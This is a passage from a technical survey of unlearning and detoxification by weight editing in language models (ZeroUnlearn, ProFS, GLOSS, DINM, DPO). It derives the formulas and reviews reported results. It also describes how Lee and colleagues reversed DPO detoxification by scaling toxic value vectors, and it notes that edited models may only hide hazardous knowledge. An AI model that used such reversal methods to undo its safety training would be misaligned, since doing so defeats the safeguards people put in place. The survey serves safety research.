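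*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) takes a middle course, combining the penalty on the old answer with training on a different answer to the same question. The model then answers fluently instead of refusing, but the new answer may be false. Yuan and colleagues warn that people could believe and repeat such false answers, and recommend that an unlearned model avoid the topic or admit ignorance.

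### The cost of writing the answers

UUE's main practical advantage is that it needs no replacement text. To use refusal methods, Fan and colleagues first had to convert the hazardous documents into questions and answers with GPT-4o. This adds work, and the forget set then covers only the facts in the generated questions, which may leave out many of the facts in the documents. Wang and colleagues left refusal training out of their WMDP comparison for this reason.

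UUE has a related gap, however. Its target depends on a δ that makes an "original answer" more likely, but the paper does not specify which part of a plain document counts as the answer.

No experiment so far compares the two kinds of target fairly. UUE and NSRU differ in the matrices they edit, the projector, the losses and the form of the training data, so comparing their scores doesn't show which target is better. A direct test would be easy with UUE, because its formula works with any target vectors. Researchers could replace −A_F with vectors that produce a refusal, keep the layers and projector the same, and measure both the free-form answers and the probability of the original answers.

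## ZeroUnlearn: blocking the direction of the original answer

When AlphaEdit inserts a refusal, the old answer can remain in the layer's output as long as the refusal outweighs it. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) is designed to prevent this by stopping the chosen layers from writing anything in the direction of the old output. Its main version uses the null space of the forgotten outputs, whereas AlphaEdit, KUDA, UUE and NSRU compute their null spaces from retained text.

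### Three aims in one objective

ZeroUnlearn needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For each one, Lin and colleagues record the key at the last token of the subject, averaging over several random prefixes. Let K_F hold these keys and M_F = WK_F the layer's original outputs for them. Let K_R hold the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, with outputs M_R = WK_R. The edited matrix W' should minimise

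‖M_Fᵀ W'K_F‖² + ‖W'K_F − M_N‖² + ‖W'K_R − M_R‖².

The orthogonality term, ‖M_Fᵀ W'K_F‖², is zero when the new outputs for the forgotten facts are at right angles to all the old ones. The neutral term pulls the new outputs towards M_N, which by default makes the model produce its end-of-text token and stop. The fidelity term penalises changes to the outputs for the Wikipedia sample.

### From the objective to a formula

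Instead of adding a matrix to W, ZeroUnlearn multiplies it from the left:

W' = DW.

D transforms the layer's ordinary output Wk, so if W maps two different keys to the same output, they will still share an output after the edit. A matrix added to W could give them different outputs.

The next step makes the orthogonality term exactly zero. A singular value decomposition of M_Fᵀ gives a matrix V whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the old outputs. The projector

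P = I − VVᵀ

deletes those directions, so M_FᵀP = 0. This P acts on the layer's outputs, unlike the P in earlier sections, which acts on its inputs. If D has the form PD̃, the orthogonality term vanishes whatever D̃ is. The method then minimises the other two terms plus ‖D̃W − W‖², which keeps the edit small. With

A = M_N K_Fᵀ + M_R K_Rᵀ and B = K_F K_Fᵀ + K_R K_Rᵀ,

setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by P gives

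P[ D̃W(B + I)Wᵀ − (A + W)Wᵀ ] = 0,

and therefore

D = P(A + W)Wᵀ [ W(B + I)Wᵀ ]⁻¹.

The formula simplifies in two special cases. If there is nothing to forget, P = I and A = WB, so D is the identity and the model does not change. If we keep the projector but drop the neutral term, D = P and the edit becomes W' = PW, which is the plain output-side projection introduced at the start, with the old outputs as the unwanted directions.

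### General ability has a penalty but no constraint

As with any output-side projection, P also deletes part of what the layer writes for ordinary text. No choice of D̃ can restore that part:

‖W'K_R − M_R‖² ≥ ‖VVᵀM_R‖²,

so the fidelity term cannot reach zero unless the retained outputs were already at right angles to the forgotten ones. Lin and colleagues describe the projector as a way to avoid the trade-off between forgetting and capacity. The inequality shows that some trade-off remains. The formula guarantees that the old direction disappears, and only a penalty protects everything else.

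The damage may be considerable even for one fact, because M_F, like UUE's targets, includes whatever else the layer contributes at that token. But the edit changes only three feed-forward layers in Llama 3.2 3B, so the remaining layers and the attention parts can still write in the blocked direction. A later section discusses whether a projection like this destroys information or only hides it.

### Why the method suits small forget sets

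Each linearly independent forgotten output removes one dimension from the layer's output space. If outputs have d dimensions and the forget set contains n facts, P keeps at least d − n dimensions. Llama 3.2 3B has d = 3,072, so 50 facts block at most 1.6% of the directions, but 1,000 facts can block about a third. With 3,072 independent outputs, P would be zero, and so would the layer's output.

For larger sets, Lin and colleagues offer ZeroUnlearn-GD, which trains an added matrix by gradient descent. It uses an input-side constraint like AlphaEdit's, with a projector computed from the Wikipedia keys. The orthogonality term becomes a penalty, so forgetting is now a soft constraint and protecting the retained sample is a hard one, the reverse of ZeroUnlearn. Forgetting more facts no longer reduces the projector's rank.

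ZeroUnlearn uses gradient descent because its exact solution requires inverting a d² × d² matrix, which for d = 3,000 would have 81 trillion entries. However, the edit E can be computed exactly without inverting that matrix. E satisfies QEH + E = Z, where Q and H are symmetric, so diagonalising Q and H splits the problem into separate equations with one unknown each. The amount of computation then grows with d³ instead of d⁶.

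### Results on 50 facts

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, with ten random selections of 50 facts. The facts came from CounterFact, ZsRE and MQuAKE, another set of factual questions. *ZeroUnlearn* defines sensitive information as inputs that may lead to harmful output, but these datasets contain ordinary facts. Another test used RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people, which is the closest of the study's datasets to private information. No dataset in the study targets toxic text or weapons knowledge.

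The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B from *ZeroUnlearn*. "Old answer" is the score for the forgotten answers on the original prompts. This score and the score on paraphrases should both be low. "Neighbours" is accuracy on related facts that the model should keep. Plain fine-tuning here means training the model on the new target output.

| Method | CounterFact: old answer | Paraphrases | Neighbours | ZsRE: old answer | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
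|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.6 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 40.4 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 30.9 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 24.4 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 30.0 |
| MEMIT | 9.6 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 30.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2 | 7.8 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 34.2 | 29.9 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 32.4 | 29.7 |

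On CounterFact, ZeroUnlearn and AlphaEdit both removed nearly all the old answers on the original prompts. ZeroUnlearn's removal carried over better to paraphrases, but it lost 23% of the neighbouring facts, while AlphaEdit lost 10%. The pattern was the same on Llama 3.2 3B.

On ZsRE, ZeroUnlearn removed less than a fifth of the old answers. It beat AlphaEdit by 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across runs. Much lower scores are possible on this test. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda) reports a one-step edit that, in the same test code, lowered the score for old answers to 4.1 without harming performance on neighbouring facts. That edit changed the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token probabilities, so the result shows that the model stopped giving the old answers but doesn't show that the knowledge was gone.

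ZeroUnlearn had little effect on general language ability. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised perplexity (higher means the model predicts ordinary text less well) from 7.47 to about 7.8, while gradient ascent raised it above 1,000. On Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on six general tests, including MMLU, also stayed close to the original model's.

RWKU was harder. Across its three difficulty levels, ZeroUnlearn lowered the score for the old answers in Llama 3.2 3B from about 39 to between 34 and 36, so roughly nine tenths remained. AlphaEdit lowered it to between 35.5 and 37.5. Two versions of NPO, one training the same three layers and one training every layer, did no better than ZeroUnlearn. But on CounterFact, both NPO versions left the score within two points of the unedited model's. The training may have been too weak to have much effect, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about NPO.

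### What the projector contributes

Lin and colleagues tested ZeroUnlearn on ZsRE without the neutral term, which by the algebra above leaves only the projection W' = PW. The projection produced 56–57% of the full method's reduction in old answers on the two Llama models and 95% on Qwen. Replacing the end-of-text target with "I don't know." or "Hello." made little difference. This may be partly because the formula weights every term equally, so 100,000 retained entries far outweigh 50 neutral targets.

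The same ablation casts some doubt on the paraphrase results. It lists a paraphrase score of 37.1 for the full method on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32.4 in the main results and 36.8 for the unedited model. If 37.1 is correct, forgetting did not carry over to new wordings of the ZsRE questions at all. The paper does not explain why the two scores for the full method differ.

Lin and colleagues also plotted the outputs of an edited layer in two dimensions. ZeroUnlearn's outputs for the forgotten facts formed a separate cluster from the original ones, while AlphaEdit's and MEMIT's overlapped with them. This separation is expected, because ZeroUnlearn forces the new outputs to be at right angles to the old ones. The plots confirm that the layer changed, but they don't show whether later layers can still recover the answer.

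### Results as the forget set grows

Lin and colleagues increased the forget set to 1,000 facts on Llama 3.2 3B. The original scores below come from the 1,000-fact experiment.

| Version | CounterFact: old answer | Neighbours | Perplexity | ZsRE: old answer | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.1 | 20.6 | 12.9 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| ZeroUnlearn, 50 facts | 0.4 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
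| ZeroUnlearn, 200 facts | 0.9 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ZeroUnlearn, 1,000 facts | 6.7 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD, 1,000 facts | 0.0 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 facts | 1.4 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 27.7 | 28.0 |

The closed-form version got worse as the number of facts grew, as expected from the rank argument. On CounterFact, old answers began to return and perplexity rose. On ZsRE, recall of old answers fell by 39% at 1,000 facts, but recall of neighbouring facts also fell by 31%, so a large part of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

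ZeroUnlearn-GD avoided the rise in perplexity. It removed more old answers than AlphaEdit on both datasets but also lost more neighbouring facts. On Qwen3-4B, the two methods were about equal at forgetting. ZeroUnlearn-GD's input-side constraint did not prevent a 40% loss of neighbouring facts on CounterFact, probably because a general Wikipedia sample contains little about those subjects.

### An outside test

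Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda also ran ZeroUnlearn on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They compared four editing methods using the same procedure for computing targets and the same retained statistics, so only the update rule differed. The results below are for Llama 2 7B after forgetting 5% of the authors. Overlap, probability and extraction strength refer to the old answers.

| Version | Overlap | Probability | Extraction strength | Model utility |
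|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Trained without these authors | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| MEMIT | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

AlphaEdit almost stopped the model from writing the old answers, but the model could still complete them when given the beginning. ZeroUnlearn brought the probability and extraction of the old answers close to those of a model never trained on the authors, which is the best evidence that it does more than change the reply. But ROME and MEMIT came nearly as close without blocking any direction, so the output projector may not be the reason.

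ZeroUnlearn also had the lowest utility of all the methods in that comparison. It was lowest again on the harder task of forgetting 10% of the authors, where the utility of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 0.60 to 0.44. That forget set has 400 questions and the model's layers have 2,048 output dimensions, so the projector could block up to a fifth of those dimensions. *GROM* presents a competing method, and its tests may not show ZeroUnlearn at its best settings, but the loss of utility is consistent with blocking that many dimensions.

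### From single facts to a field such as virology

If each WMDP question represented one fact, the closed-form edit could block up to 3,668 of the 4,096 output dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, which would leave the edited layers almost useless. Knowledge of harmless virology would degrade first, because its outputs probably share many directions with those for the hazardous material. ZeroUnlearn-GD avoids the limit on rank, but it still needs a list of facts.

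For that reason, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda left all four editing methods out of their WMDP tests. *GROM* shows that a one-step formula can work on raw text if it does not have to block every old output. Its method collects keys at every token of the biology papers, pushes their outputs in one random direction, and uses weights to balance this against retention, much as MEMIT does. Llama 3 8B's biology accuracy fell from 73% to 29%, and its MMLU score from 65% to 55%.

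Knowledge of a field also includes the ability to combine facts. MQuAKE's original questions could have tested this because they require several facts in sequence, but Lin and colleagues split them into single-fact questions. Their results therefore do not show whether a model could still use a forgotten fact as a step in its reasoning. They also did not retrain or quantize the edited models to see whether the answers came back. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes model editing as suppressing behaviour only for the specific facts it targets, and ZeroUnlearn's results do not support a broader claim for virology.

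## ProFS: projecting toxic directions out of the weights, layer by layer

ProFS (projection filter for subspaces) finds a few directions in each layer that toxic outputs share and removes them from the feed-forward layer's output. Unlike ZeroUnlearn, it does not start from a list of facts, because no such list exists for toxicity. It builds on earlier work that traced toxic text to particular columns of the feed-forward matrices.

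### Toxic value vectors and the bypass account of DPO

The output of a feed-forward layer, v = Wk, is a sum of the columns of W, weighted by the entries of the key k. Researchers call these columns value vectors. Comparing a value vector with the model's output vector for each word shows which words the value vector promotes.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. They trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a single direction, to distinguish toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then collected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of them from the model's final vector lowered the average toxicity score on the hardest RealToxicityPrompts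 from 0.453 to 0.305.

Training the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but the weights barely changed and the toxic value vectors stayed almost identical. Small changes in many earlier layers added up to an offset that steered the model's internal vector away from the inputs that activate the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses toxicity without removing it. To confirm this, they took seven toxic value vectors and multiplied the weights that activate them by ten. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, and perplexity hardly changed.

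Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Lee, later revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They set the activations of the 256 most toxic value vectors to their levels after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward units, including units that push the output away from toxicity. The weights still changed very little, so it still holds that DPO leaves toxic value vectors in place. But toxicity involves more than a few columns of W, which is a reason to edit a subspace instead.

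### DINM: tuning one toxic layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, tried to change the toxic weights directly. Their method, DINM (detoxifying with intraoperative neural monitoring), needs one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe reply. It selects the layer where the internal vectors for the two replies are farthest apart, then trains that layer's last feed-forward matrix so that the model gives the safe reply, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on an ordinary question. DINM also adds a fixed instruction to the end of every request.

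The accompanying test, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts. On variations of the edited request, including new questions and attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. Adding the instruction without changing the weights produced about half of this improvement.

The edited Mistral model also refused some harmless questions, such as which city is home to the International Criminal Court. Wang and colleagues describe DINM as an attempt to erase toxic regions, but when they measured the edited matrix with a probe, it was only 2.72% less toxic. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to refuse.

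### From sentence pairs to a weight edit

ProFS involves no training. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) starts with 500 of the sentence pairs that Lee and colleagues generated. For each pair, a model continued the same Wikipedia opening twice, once with a toxicity classifier steering it towards toxic words.

At each layer to be edited, every sentence becomes one vector of dimension d. The vectors of the toxic sentences form the rows of a matrix X⁺, and those of their harmless partners form the rows of X⁻. Subtracting them gives the difference matrix

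T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻.

The next step protects common words. Let μ be the average of the harmless vectors. ProFS removes this direction from every difference:

T = T₀ (I − μμᵀ / ‖μ‖²).

A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in order of how much of the remaining differences they account for. The first r of them define the toxic subspace, and the edit deletes that subspace from the layer's output:

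P_toxic = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_r v_rᵀ,  W' = (I − P_toxic) W.

This is the output-side projection from the first section, with P_toxic in place of Q. Each layer has its own μ and P_toxic. The edited model has the same size and speed as the original.

To interpret the directions, Uppaal and colleagues listed the words each one promotes in layer 14 of GPT-2. The average μ promoted commas and words such as "the" and "and". The first two singular vectors promoted mainly swear words and mild insults. The third promoted words such as "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth promoted words such as "nation" and "globalization", so these two reflected topic more than toxicity.

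### Why common words survive the edit

The method rests on a factor model, which treats each sentence vector as a sum of four parts: common words, toxicity, context and noise. For a matched pair,

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺,
x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻.

The numbers a⁺ and a⁻ give the strength of the common-word direction μ. The columns of B are the toxic directions and those of C the context directions, while f and g say how strongly each is present in this pair. The vectors u⁺ and u⁻ are noise. Both sentences have the same context term, so it cancels in the difference:

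x⁺ − x⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + (u⁺ − u⁻).

Subtraction removes the harmless context, and projecting out μ then removes the first term, which carries the harmless common words. This leaves the toxic part plus noise.

Every direction that ProFS finds is perpendicular to μ, so P_toxic μ = 0. Suppose the layer writes cμ + Cg for a harmless sentence. After the edit, it writes

cμ + (I − P_toxic) Cg.

The edit leaves the common-word part unchanged, which matters because μ nearly coincides with the direction in which the sentence vectors have the most energy. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that removes μ, toxicity in GPT-2 fell to 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for normal ProFS, but perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9. Without that step, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and an invented Latin name.

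The context part has no such guarantee, as with any output-side projection. Cancelling context in the difference keeps it from being mistaken for toxicity, but a single direction can still carry both, for example in a harmless sentence about sexual health.

ProFS is therefore a weaker constraint than restricting edits to the null space of harmless activations, which would require P_toxic Wk = 0 for every retained key k. In GPT-2, ProFS protects only one of 1,024 directions. Removing many leading directions of harmless text from T, instead of only μ, could strengthen the protection but would probably also remove some of the toxic signal.

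The cancellation is also imperfect because some pairs match poorly. In one example, about national netball associations, the supposedly toxic sentence is an ordinary sports story about a cancelled tournament. Such pairs add differences in topic, which may be why the third and fourth singular vectors resemble politics and opinion writing.

A Mistral model edited with ProFS could still use offensive words harmlessly in at least a few cases. For example, it could explain the history of a swear word and write about why slurs hurt people.

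### Choosing the rank and the layers

If r, the number of directions removed per layer, is too small, toxic directions remain, and if it is too large, the edit deletes ordinary content. Uppaal and colleagues first applied ScreeNot, a statistical method for separating signal from noise in singular values, which most often suggested two or three directions per layer. They then tuned r by cross-validation and chose two for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models. GPT-2's third direction was already about topic, and they do not report what all ten directions encode in the larger models.

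The choice of layers had a large effect in GPT-2:

| Edited layers | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model much more toxic, and editing every layer damaged it without reducing toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to early layers handling simpler features of the text and later layers encoding meaning. In *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), Duan, Yin and colleagues later criticised layer-by-layer subspaces as noisy outside the middle layers.

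In the main experiments, the GPT-2 edit starts at layer 11 according to the paper's main text, but at layer 15 according to its appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the headline GPT-2 scores exactly match the row for layers 15–24.

### Results against DPO

The main comparison covers five models released between 2019 and 2023. ProFS used 500 sentence pairs and DPO used 2,000. Toxicity is the average score, in percent, on the hardest RealToxicityPrompts. Capability is the average accuracy on seven tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. The team did not run these seven tests on GPT-2. Each cell lists the scores for the original model, DPO and ProFS, in that order.

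| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 / 36.4 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 32.5 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 / 36.4 / 30.4 | 7.5 / 7.5 / 8.0 | 64.2 / 65.3 / 63.6 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 / 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.2 / 8.4 / 8.8 | 63.6 / 63.7 / 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 / 45.3 / 43.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 13.8 | 51.6 / 51.6 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 / 43.7 / 37.4 | 13.2 / 14.0 / 14.5 | 51.9 / 52.5 / 52.5 |

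ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did on four models and less on Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. Neither method had much effect on OPT. ProFS raised perplexity on every model except OPT, including by 9% on GPT-2 and 7% on Mistral.

The average capability score stayed within a point of the original model's, but individual scores changed more. Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 74.0% to 71.0%. None of the seven tests focuses on subjects close to toxicity, such as sexual health or discrimination, where an output-side projection is most likely to cause harm.

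DPO did unusually badly in this comparison. It lowered GPT-2's toxicity by 24%, whereas Lee and colleagues reduced it by 54% with DPO on the same model, after training on about 6,000 pairs. Using the full set of 24,576 pairs, Yang and colleagues report reductions of 61% on GPT-2 and 62% on Mistral-7B. ProFS reduced toxicity by 44% on GPT-2 and 28% on Mistral-7B. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the three studies scored toxicity somewhat differently, but ProFS's lead over DPO probably depends on how little training DPO received.

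The stronger DPO training raised Mistral's log perplexity, as reported by Yang and colleagues, from 1.76 to 2.01, which is a 28% increase in perplexity. On GPT-2, perplexity rose by only 7%, slightly less than with ProFS. Well-trained DPO therefore did better than ProFS on both toxicity and perplexity for GPT-2, while on Mistral it removed more toxicity but raised perplexity more.

Uppaal and colleagues also compared ProFS with other detoxification methods on GPT-2. DExperts, which uses two extra models to adjust each word as the main model generates text, lowered toxicity to 13.9%, compared with 26.8% for ProFS. But its text was less fluent, and the extra models make it slower.

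### Small samples and flipped labels

ProFS needs very few examples. The table shows GPT-2's toxicity after each method used the same number of pairs.

| Pairs | DPO (%) | ProFS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 28.6 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 |

ProFS already had most of its effect with 50 pairs, while DPO had hardly any. Results from very small samples varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4 points at five pairs and 7 at ten. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187.

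The factor model helps explain this efficiency. If the noise is random and independent, the error in the estimated toxic subspace is at most proportional to

1/√n + 1/√d,

where n is the number of pairs. With d = 1,024, going from 50 to 500 pairs cuts this bound by more than half. Beyond that, the term 1/√d makes up a growing share of the bound, so additional pairs help less and less.

In another test, the researchers swapped the toxic and harmless labels in some of the 500 pairs. With half the labels swapped, DPO slightly raised GPT-2's toxicity, to 51.4%. ProFS still lowered it to 28.2%, compared with 26.8% when all the labels were correct.

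Swapping the labels of a pair turns its row t in the difference matrix T into −t. This doesn't change the singular vectors, because they depend only on TᵀT, which is a sum of terms ttᵀ, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ. The average μ does change, but toxic and harmless sentences have nearly the same average direction.

This robustness means that ProFS ignores which sentence in a pair is toxic. It would delete almost the same directions if every label were swapped. It removes the whole axis between toxic and harmless text, including the outputs of units that push away from toxicity. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO strengthens these outputs. The test covers only swapped labels. Pairs that differ in topic, or in which neither sentence is toxic, would still add misleading directions.

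### ProFS as a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS does more cleanly what DPO does in its first training step. They use a simplified model that predicts the next word y from a sentence vector x with a single matrix:

p(y|x) ∝ exp( w_yᵀ W x ),

where w_y is the output vector for the word y. If y⁺ is the toxic next word and y⁻ the harmless one, the first DPO step changes W by a multiple of

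Σ ( w_{y⁻} (x⁻)ᵀ − w_{y⁺} (x⁺)ᵀ ),

summed over all pairs. Inserting the factor model splits the contribution of each pair into four parts:

−w_{y⁺}(Bf)ᵀ + (w_{y⁻} − w_{y⁺})(Cg)ᵀ + (a⁻w_{y⁻} − a⁺w_{y⁺})μᵀ + noise.

The first part counteracts the toxic directions, as intended. But the context no longer cancels, because the two next words have different output vectors. The common-word direction also remains. DPO has to average out these unwanted parts over many pairs. ProFS first subtracts the sentence vectors, then removes μ and keeps only the strongest remaining directions, which is why it is described as a denoised DPO step.

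The derivation omits the normalising factor in p(y|x), which Uppaal and colleagues say cancels. It cancels only when both continuations have the same preceding text. This is true at the first word, but there the two sentence vectors are still identical and contain no toxic difference. At later words, the missing term would subtract an average output vector from each w_y. The exact formula is therefore wrong, but the update still consists of the same sentence vectors, so the general argument holds.

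They also checked the connection in GPT-2 by measuring how much of DPO's first gradient lies in the toxic subspace. The share was well above a random matrix's, and it grew with the number of pairs and towards the later layers. Both methods also made swear words less likely and common words more likely, and each edited layer added to the effect.

This evidence connects ProFS to the start of DPO training, but the finished models differ. DPO bypasses the toxic value vectors, while ProFS removes their components in the toxic subspace from every edited layer. The attack that Lee and colleagues used amplifies these vectors, so it should be less effective against ProFS, although Uppaal and colleagues did not test this.

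### Beyond toxicity

The same procedure works with other kinds of paired text. Uppaal and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs of better and worse chatbot replies. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the edited model's replies beat the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. With another dataset, divided by type of harm, the rate ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity.

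These rates measure the judge's preference between replies, not whether the model had lost any dangerous knowledge. When asked how to build a fake banking page to steal passwords, the edited model replied that this was impossible, then added that the user could try and would probably succeed. The judge preferred this reply to the original model's.

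## GLOSS: one toxic subspace for the whole model

ProFS computes a separate toxic subspace for each layer. GLOSS (global toxic subspace suppression) pools directions from many layers into one subspace and deletes it from the output of every feed-forward layer it edits. Duan, Yin and colleagues first proposed the method with four steps in *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), and Duan and colleagues reduced it to three in 2026. They motivate the method with experiments on GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B.

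### Why silencing toxic vectors has little effect

Toxicity doesn't seem to be confined to a few toxic value vectors. Duan and colleagues ranked all value vectors by their similarity to a toxicity probe, set the activations of the top 500 to zero and had the models continue the hardest RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 on GPT-2 and 0.04 on Qwen3. GPT-2 scored 0.48 on these prompts in the ProFS experiments, so most of its toxicity remained.

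The explanation they offer is that other vectors can rebuild the toxic output. Let t be a toxic direction of length 1, w_i the i-th value vector and k_i its activation. The layer's output along t is

t·v = Σ k_i (w_i·t).

A vector that points away from t has a negative w_i·t, so it normally lowers the sum. If its activation k_i is also negative, the product is positive and the vector adds toxicity. Duan and colleagues reversed the sign of several non-toxic vectors and found that the reversed vectors promoted mostly swear words.

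The nonlinear functions in the models Yang and colleagues studied let small negative values through, so negative activations are common. They counted them in about half of the feed-forward units in three larger models and in 87% of those in GPT-2. They also found reversed vectors that promote swear words. One of these, vector 1307 in layer 11 of GPT-2, appears in both studies.

The small drop in toxicity may have a simpler explanation, though. The 500 silenced vectors are only about half a percent of all value vectors in either model, and many of the others may be mildly toxic in the ordinary way. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining toxicity comes from these and how much from reversed vectors. Projection removes both contributions, because (I − ttᵀ)W sets every w_i·t to zero, so the sum is zero for any activations.

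Sorting vectors into toxic and non-toxic is also harder when toxicity has more than one direction. Yang and colleagues built a toxic subspace from 128 toxic value vectors in GPT-2 and found that a vector could point towards toxicity along one direction of the subspace and away from it along another.

### Do toxic directions carry over between layers?

The case for a single subspace depends on different layers writing toxicity in the same directions. Duan and colleagues first extracted each layer's leading direction from 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, much as ProFS does. In Qwen3-0.6B, the directions from layers 7, 21 and 22 promoted swear words, while those from layers 0, 12 and 27 promoted unrelated words such as "selected" and "Conference". In GPT-2's last layer, the leading direction promoted "and" and "the". A method that deletes the leading direction from every layer would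 therefore remove some directions that have little to do with toxicity.

Next, they took a toxic direction d from a middle layer and added it, multiplied by 100, to the average activation x of an early or late layer. The words closest to the result changed from neutral ones to swear words. They regard this as strong evidence that layers share toxic directions, but the test could hardly have failed. With E for the matrix that converts a vector into word scores,

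E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed.

The same E applies at every layer, so if d promotes swear words, a large enough multiple of d will promote them for any x. The result does not show that the early layer itself uses d.

The comparison of directions between layers is more informative. The leading directions of layers 13 and 14 in GPT-2 are almost identical, as are those of layers 20 and 21 in Qwen3, but other pairs of layers are much less similar. This supports the claim that neighbouring layers share a few directions, which is weaker than the claim that every layer uses the same subspace.

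### From candidate directions to one subspace

GLOSS starts with the same kind of difference matrix as ProFS and takes the top singular vectors of each layer as candidates. It then scores each candidate v by the words it promotes:

score(v) = (number of v's top m words that are on a list of bad words) / m.

Candidates pass if their score exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, usually two. A principal component analysis of these candidates finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of their variation, and GLOSS keeps enough of them to cover 75% or 80%. The edit has the same form as in ProFS,

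W'_l = (I − P_toxic) W_l,

but with the same P_toxic in every edited layer l. The subspace is small: 8 of 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B, 8 of 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B and at most 14 in any of the six models tested.

A singular vector has no fixed sign, so v and −v are equally valid results, but they promote different words. The published algorithm scores only one of them, so it could miss a toxic direction whose sign comes out reversed. The projection would be the same for either sign.

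ProFS protects the common-word direction μ of each layer it edits. GLOSS's combined subspace does not guarantee this protection, because a direction from layer 20, for example, need not be perpendicular to μ in layer 10.

GLOSS also seems to need more data than ProFS, which achieved most of its effect on GPT-2 with 50 sentence pairs. On Qwen3-8B, GLOSS lowered toxicity from 0.452 to 0.428 with 50 pairs, 0.326 with 200 and 0.253 with 500. Using more than 500 pairs barely reduced it further.

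### Results on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B

The main comparison uses the hardest RealToxicityPrompts and about 1,500 longer English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts. The Detoxify classifier scores the first ten tokens of each continuation. Higher scores are better for both fluency (avoiding repetition) and consistency (similarity to a reference article). Supervised safety tuning is ordinary fine-tuning on safe examples.

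| Model and version | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, Polyglot | Perplexity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 | 5.414 | 0.436 |
| Safety tuning | 0.415 | 0.590 | 10.73 | 4.867 | 0.407 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 | 5.406 | 0.422 |
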